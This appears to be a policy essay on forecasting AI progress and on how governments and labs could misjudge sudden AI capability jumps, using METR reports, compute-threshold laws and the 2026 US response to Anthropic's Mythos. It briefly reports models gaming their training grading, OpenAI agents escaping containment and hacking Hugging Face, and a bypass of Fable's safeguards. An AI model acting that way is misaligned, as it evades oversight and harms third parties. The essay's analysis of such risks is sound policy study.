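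Forecasters can't extrapolate the first solution to a famous unsolved problem from earlier scores, because there are none. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI seems to have solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the researchers' median estimate was about 28 years too late. Todd had given such a solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected AI to be much better at answering difficult questions than at having new ideas.

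The best candidate for a real jump may be Anthropic's Mythos family of models. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", those whose answers a computer can check. METR relied mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and thought it fitted one substantial jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. This is a forum comment based on a handful of data points, but it shows that a jump and a steeper trend can happen together and are hard to tell apart at the time.

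### Gradual progress and AI that does AI research

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, made an influential case for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already be very valuable, and many companies would be competing to improve it, so few large and easy gains would be left for a single project to find. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

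"Gradual" change in this sense can still be fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy normally does. Forbes Australia reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His worry was that models learn to game the grading they receive in training. The remark is about timing and doesn't contradict his earlier argument, because smooth progress can pass every important threshold within three years if it is fast enough.

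Abrupt change could come from AI that improves AI. Better models speed up research, which then produces still better models. If a year's worth of progress at the old rate now takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the last, five years of progress will fit into less than twelve months. If each takes nine-tenths as long as the last, the same progress will take just over two years. Both paths start at the same speed, so an observer could not tell them apart in the first six months, which is the difficulty carmakers had with substitution curves.

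METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this loop had started. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. Capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

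Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and the computing power used in training. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, which therefore have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
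2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power does not change, research output grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up output two- to threefold then needs four to nine times the labour.
3. The easiest ideas go first, and faster research uses them up sooner. Holding the new pace for several months pushes the requirement up further, to perhaps ten times.

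Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, calls the last figure very uncertain. The second step is especially fragile. If experiments matter more than labour, AI would have to speed up labour even more to double overall progress, which might make one doubt that it had done so.

There is a little experimental evidence that newer models speed up research more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested only one task, whose result is unusually easy to measure.

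Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI will soon do AI research without human help, but only moderately more confident that this would lead to an explosion of progress. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power blocks any large gain from extra labour. Computing power could still become the limit a bit later, which Davidson always thought was more plausible.

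By AI Impacts' measure, a year at double speed is a jump of only one year, which fits easily with the continuous view. A path on which each doubling takes half as long as the last is harder to reconcile with that view, because eventually even monthly measurements would show what looks like a leap. The evidence so far is compatible with both paths, but it favours taking the faster one seriously, since few people expected the loop to be this strong by 2026.

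### How different groups of forecasters did

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only by a little. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

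An earlier tournament run by the same institute had a similar result. In 2022 it asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters tend to assume that things will change slowly and that past frequencies will hold. This keeps them from overreacting to news when they forecast politics, but it may explain why their estimate was so low here.

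Forecasters closer to the technology have also had to revise their predictions repeatedly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she decided she had been much too conservative. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts regularly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) brought forward the date by which a lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, with Kokotajlo's estimate moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the team changed its dates only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

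Three months later, METR's assessment surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect AI to replace human researchers at a leading lab sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

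Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress, as the same group did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an unsigned tally of bold public claims. Four of the five claims settled by August had failed, including Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The tally deliberately selects the boldest predictions, so it is weak evidence about experts in general, but it suggests that Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders may be a bit generous.

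Todd's comparison has limits. He chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030. The misses are also not independent, because someone who wrongly expected the faster trend of 2024 to fade would have guessed too low on mathematics, coding and time horizons. That would be one mistake counted three times. People's general difficulty with exponential growth may have contributed, but Todd's account suggests that the main problem was deciding which exponential trend to extrapolate.

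### Benchmarks, use and revenue

Forecasters were much further out on some kinds of question than on others.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
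| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

It is fairer to compare the forecasts by how far off they were in time than in percentages. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in 2030, so his forecast was off by more than three years. The time horizon reached its forecast level about eight months early, and revenue did so at least five months early. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they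 were right.

This pattern makes sense if benchmark scores improve faster than performance on the work they are supposed to represent. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

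Other tests on real work give similar results. Epoch AI, which produces the capabilities index, gave six models some of its own employees' tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of staff, not even the two that top its index. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in one area.

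*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses in-house figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. Naam compared the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time at work with the length METR's trend implies for the same models. The trend's figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

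The size of the gap in Naam's ratios is uncertain, but its direction fits what METR and Epoch found. Naam estimated time horizons from the capabilities index because METR had not measured all these models. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anybody, which would lower the figure. His objection is weaker against METR's work at Anthropic, which was about the pace of progress itself. AI that completes only short tasks reliably could still speed up research a lot if people use it for thousands of them every day.

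Forecasters mostly expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. But anyone who takes a high score as proof that a model can do the whole job will, at least for now, expect too much of it, so a person could make both errors about the same model.

### Forecasts of harm

Errors in forecasts of harm are the hardest to score. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to manage that before 2030, but testing showed that a model already had.

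The experts misjudged when the capability would arrive by at least five years, but nobody knows whether their risk estimates were also wrong. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7 per cent under their lower estimate and 98.5 per cent under their higher one, so one such year hardly helps to choose between them. Showing that the higher estimate was too high would take decades without an epidemic, and the models would have changed completely by then.

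Forecasters' errors about AI capabilities don't show that their forecasts of harm are wrong in the same direction, because harm depends on what people do with a capability and on the defences they meet, and benchmarks measure neither. Superforecasters' poor results on mathematics don't show that they also underestimate catastrophes, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists doesn't show that his warnings about dangerous AI are exaggerated. The record does suggest that a government should be wary of any plan that counts on a dangerous capability being years away, because forecasters have most often been wrong about when capabilities will arrive.

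## How governments' frames could misjudge an AI jump

Governments that want to be ready for dangerous AI have to act on forecasts like these, but their position is only partly like that of Polaroid and Kodak. A government has no old product to protect, so it should find it easier than Kodak did to commit money. It can also change the rules by delaying a model's release or ordering a lab to report what it has built, whereas Kodak could not ban digital cameras while it worked out a plan.

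Having no competitor also makes mistakes harder to notice, though. Nokia's managers eventually learned from falling sales that something was wrong. A government with a mistaken AI policy may learn nothing until an accident happens, and then voters will want action at once. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who have noticed this will tend to do little before an accident and intervene heavily after it.

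Governments are also worse placed to notice a jump, because news of it starts inside a lab. Bad news at Nokia had to get past several layers of managers, but news about AI also has to get past a lab's executives and lawyers before it reaches an official, who then tries to convince a minister. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what happens inside these companies. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best one it had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Labs can have decent reasons for secrecy, and Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that could help other developers. But officials who rely on published material still don't learn what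 was withheld.

### Pearl Harbor and the warnings that nobody picked out

Officials can also have the right information and fail to recognize its importance. The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months before the attack of December 1941. In a September message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships were in each. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so the request was less conspicuous then than it is in hindsight. Wohlstetter called the telling messages signals and the irrelevant or misleading ones noise. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of evidence but no way to pick out the important part beforehand.

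People's expectations affected what they noticed. On 27 November Washington warned its Pacific commanders that war might be close, and the navy's message named likely targets in South-East Asia. The army's commander in Hawaii worried mainly about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of planes, but the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

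Wohlstetter's critics doubt that there were many warning signs to pick out. David Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor*, objected that none of the intercepted messages mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Erik Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with attacks that governments had prevented, and found that general warnings are common but seldom change anything, while precise ones work if leaders are willing to listen. Six months after Pearl Harbor, codebreakers identified Midway as the next target, and the American navy was waiting there.

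The recent history of AI fits Dahl's account fairly well. People had warned for years that AI might become dangerous, but the United States had no federal framework for reviewing new models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the president's June order on AI to that announcement, which was a precise warning about a named model. Wohlstetter's problem remains for any jump that a lab doesn't announce. At one point, companies released six models in three months, and an official who reads that each one set some record must guess which record matters.

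### AI as a normal technology

The best-argued case for officials to stay calm comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. It distinguishes the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and diffusion, meaning the spread of those products through the economy. A benchmark measures only the method. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind capability, because institutions and regulators limit how fast anyone can change. A hospital, for example, cannot rebuild its procedures every time a lab releases a model.

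Carmakers faced much the same problem when electric cars arrived before the chargers did. The economic record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since benchmark scores have risen far faster than AI's measurable effect on employment and output.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government that treats each record score as an emergency will do harm. For example, it might restrict powerful models to a few licensed companies. That would concentrate power in those companies and leave fewer people working on defences, and the rules could easily remain after the fear had passed. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments reduce their uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. The concern about acting too early doesn't depend on their view of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that takes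 extreme risks seriously, also warns that it can entrench ineffective policies.

The online essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that is so, it doesn't show that the thesis is wrong. A more serious objection is that some dangers don't depend on diffusion. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). This didn't require any bank or hospital to adopt AI first. Labs also use their own models almost immediately, so AI research can speed up while the rest of the economy changes little. Slow diffusion gives a government time to deal with lost jobs or bad medical software, but very little protection against one lab's agents or one competent attacker.

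Narayanan and Kapoor have been more careful about this than some of their readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that people had warmed to the thesis after being disappointed by GPT-5, because it was never a prediction that models would stop improving. In November 2025 they published a list of shared views with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger general system, that such a system would not be normal at all if it came soon, and that governments should build the capacity to track what labs are doing.

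So the thesis has a limit that its authors accept, but its title spreads more easily than its argument. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, predicts that people will misread the phrase and notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI is already causing. A minister who knows only the title could use it to dismiss either kind of problem.

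### A race and a product

Research on how governments write about AI mostly covers official strategies. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then fitted it to the country's existing picture of itself. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reported an experiment that sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. These studies show that governments have frames and that framing gets attention, but neither tests whether a frame leads to worse decisions. National strategies are also weaker evidence because governments, like companies writing shareholder letters, write them to impress people.

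American officials often describe AI as a race with China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The race is real, and a country that slows down alone may well fall behind. But under this frame, how officials judge a jump depends on which country made it. If a Chinese model suddenly became able to hack into power stations, Washington would treat it as an emergency, but it might see the same ability in an American model as a win.

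Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND, divides the supposed AI race into five, including races to build the most advanced AI, spread it through the economy and avoid a large disaster. He argues that treating any of them as a sprint leads to bad strategy, because the winner gets a stream of benefits, reduced by the cost of accidents, rather than a single prize at the finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents. Another starts two years later with the same gains but loses only $20 billion a year. Its total net gain would match the first country's eight years after the first country started. Jackson expects accidents to be routine, since companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. His argument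 depends on the assumption that accidents will be costly enough to matter but small enough to survive.

European law treats AI more as a product. The EU's AI Act grew out of product-safety rules, and most of its duties begin when a company puts a system on the market. That timing suits toys and lifts, which seldom hurt anyone before they leave the factory. But an AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, and a lab can use a model for months without selling it. A regulator who thinks of AI as a product will tend to look for a jump on the day of release, and so may notice it late.

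### Laws that count computing power

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them. Several have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A developer can calculate it from chips and hours before the model is finished, and can't lower it by making the model score badly on a test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look from regulators.

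The two best-known laws set the filter at different heights:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Models below the threshold** | The European Commission can designate them for their capabilities or reach | Outside the law unless the legislature changes it |
| **Size of company** | Any | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
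| **Main duties** | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |

In December 2026 it became clear how much the compute threshold in California's SB 53 could miss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not the Kaplan of the fibre-optic studies), published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on how the company's models had improved since 2023. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*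 (2026) reports. Anyone relying on public estimates would therefore have believed that SB 53 covered models it did not.

California's law might still cover Anthropic, because it applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, had exceeded it. If so, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, but it can release a very capable model below the threshold without the report that California requires for larger ones. The law does not apply at all to a lab efficient enough to keep every model below the threshold.

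The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so it should cover many of the models that California's misses. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first, and for that it relies largely on what the developer tells it.

A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as algorithms improve. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by g every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 after this many years:

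ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

That takes 3.3 years if g is 2 and 2.1 years if g is 3. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10^25. With g at 3, the change would give regulators about two more years. It would also cover much weaker models from less efficient developers. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains its models so efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although the company is also praising its own efficiency.

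Other measures taken from training can also be poor guides to capabilities. Radar Digital describes three Claude models that were nearly identical after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They later scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Kaplan credits reinforcement learning for such gains. Conversely, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining results have been improving four to ten times faster in 2026 than before, with no matching acceleration in its models' capabilities.

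When President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training, it was reasonable to think that the models trained with the most computing power would be the most capable. California turned that belief into a routine by putting the number in a statute, much as Kasper's engineers kept judging new aligners by the criteria for old ones. The state's legislators foresaw this problem and required its technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes.

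The compute threshold was probably not the only reason California's law, SB 53, failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face. McCandlish blames that threshold, which is set at 10^26. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, but they could have been referring to SB 53's limits on which incidents count. Most incidents must involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody could fail that test however large the model, so lowering the compute threshold might have changed nothing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the same incident was reportable in Europe, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the incident, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI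 asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### Washington in June 2026

The American government's response to Mythos is the closest thing so far to a test of how a state reacts to an AI jump. It began reasonably quickly, with the president signing an executive order on 2 June after Anthropic announced the model in April. FAS, a science policy organization, calls the result the first federal review framework for the most capable models. The same administration had previously rescinded orders on AI oversight.

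Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing what they can do, which avoids the problem with using compute as the measure. But the tests cover only hacking, because officials based their definition on the last surprise. A model that made a similar leap in biology would not qualify, however dangerous it was.

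The White House invited the heads of the big AI companies to a signing of the order in May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called that morning to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and let China take the lead. The order Trump later signed provided for 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft, according to Lawfare. After the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a government with no settled procedure would improvise under pressure when a threat came, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

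On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

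Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would get similar help from models the government had not restricted, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The controls ended on 30 June after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

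The government acted abruptly, but it used export controls, which are meant to keep goods out of foreign hands. This resembles what Gilbert found at newspapers, where managers who felt threatened committed more money but clung to old routines. Export controls sort people by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone can trick a model into helping with a hack. An official who thought of Fable as a munition would naturally use them, and Anthropic had encouraged the comparison by stressing how dangerous Mythos was.

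It is harder to judge whether the response was adequate. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added safeguards, so less than three weeks of disruption may have led to a real improvement. But if the trick was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, the government disrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users for very little benefit. Officials have not published the evidence that would settle this.

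The voluntary framework was not ready until early August, about four months after the Mythos announcement. That is quick for a government, but at recent rates, the length of software tasks the best models can handle roughly doubles in four months.

### Misjudgement or politics

All of this assumes that officials were trying to judge a technology, but they may have been retaliating against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them from being used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June controls were an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

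OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad release on 8 July. But OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, argues that the two episodes amount to a licensing system. It considers retaliation a serious possibility, but acknowledges that another administration might have restricted Mythos too.

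Interests probably also shaped the delay in May. A company that wants no rules has an incentive to talk about the race with China, just as carmakers talked about the lack of chargers. The president may still have believed the argument about China.

Legal commentators had already noticed how much the June order left to officials' discretion. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Officials with wide discretion don't have to give reasons for their decisions, so outsiders can't tell honest mistakes from political favours.

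Internal records could distinguish between the two explanations. If officials had never tried the trick on GPT-5.5, they probably misjudged how unusual Fable's weakness was. If they had tried it, found that it worked and still acted only against Anthropic, politics would be the better explanation. Outsiders have nothing close to that level of access. As of October, the administration had not even made public which models its framework covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

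## How AI labs could misjudge their own systems

Officials learn most of what they know about a new model from the lab that built it, so they can easily adopt the lab's mistakes about it. Unlike the companies in the classic studies, labs create the discontinuity themselves. They see each model before anyone outside does, and their leaders tend to expect progress slightly sooner than it comes.

A lab is therefore unlikely to doubt that more capable models are coming. It is more likely to misjudge what a particular model will do and how dangerous that is. Still, even the pace of progress can surprise people who work on the models. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that capabilities "have grown faster than we expected" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

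### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Google is the closest business case. It had a capable chatbot at least two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, an engineer named Daniel De Freitas began the chatbot as a side project, and Google described it in a research paper in 2020. Noam Shazeer, who joined De Freitas, had helped develop the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

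The Google researchers De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionize how people searched the internet. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot and later to offer a public demonstration, but executives repeatedly turned them down. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said leaders rejected even a limited release because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise to release their work. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company.

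According to current and former employees, executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion of revenue in 2022. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more than a startup's (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*).

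The evidence supports the safety explanation better than it supports cannibalization, in which Google protected search as Polaroid protected film. The employees said that executives feared a public demonstration could harm the advertising business, but embarrassing answers could do that even if nobody gave up searching, so cannibalization remains an inference. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that Pichai repeated the safety explanation in April 2026. He would naturally prefer it to admitting that Google missed the market, but Nemade gave much the same reason for a decision that Google made before ChatGPT existed.

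Google abandoned its caution, and seems to have done so mainly because a rival had released a chatbot. After ChatGPT's success, Google declared a "code red", and in February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, saying it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Executives admitted that accuracy was still a problem, and Google's first previews contained factual errors. Mollman (2023) reports that employees then questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a staff meeting.

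Google has since recovered. It renamed Bard Gemini, and its Gemini models are now among the strongest available to the public. So an incumbent in AI can start late and catch up, at least if it has as much money and research talent as Google. The case is less reassuring about safety, because it suggests that a lab may release a model it considers unready soon after a competitor releases its own, without having learned anything new about the danger. But Google was mostly worried about wrong or offensive answers, and a lab might wait longer to release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

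### From a named danger to a safeguard

Labs now try to settle such decisions beforehand by publishing a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities to look for and what to do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July.

It begins with a list of capabilities. Anthropic names four:

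1. Helping people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
2. Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
3. Carrying out sabotage from inside an organization that relies heavily on the AI.
4. Automating research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, including AI itself.

Anthropic then gathers evidence about how close its models are to each, without committing to a fixed set of tests. Its experts combine test results with whatever else they know and write a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis if a much more capable model appears in between. The reports cover released models and the riskiest of those that Anthropic uses only internally.

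The next step is to compare the evidence with a threshold. The most exact one is for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is:

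3 × 3 = 9

At double speed, one year contains two such years of progress:

9 × 9 = 81

Even a numerical threshold leaves a lot to judgement. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If METR and Anthropic mean the same thing by the earlier pace, that estimate is right at the threshold, and its plausible range extends well above and below. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

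Safeguards come last. For known weapons, they include restricted access, protection against model theft, and filters that block dangerous requests and answers. For automated research, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of problems. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the risk assessment is good enough, then inform the board. Anthropic promises an outside review if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its public version omits important information.

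A frame can do the most damage at the beginning of this process, because a danger that nobody at the lab thinks of gets no threshold and no safeguard. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's aligner carefully, but their criteria left out the part that mattered.

### Dangers missing from the list

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about superhuman AI, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They argued that the labs prepare for dangers they can foresee and treat the rest as small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough, yet it also promised to make a compelling case that no danger it left unexamined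 carried substantial risk.

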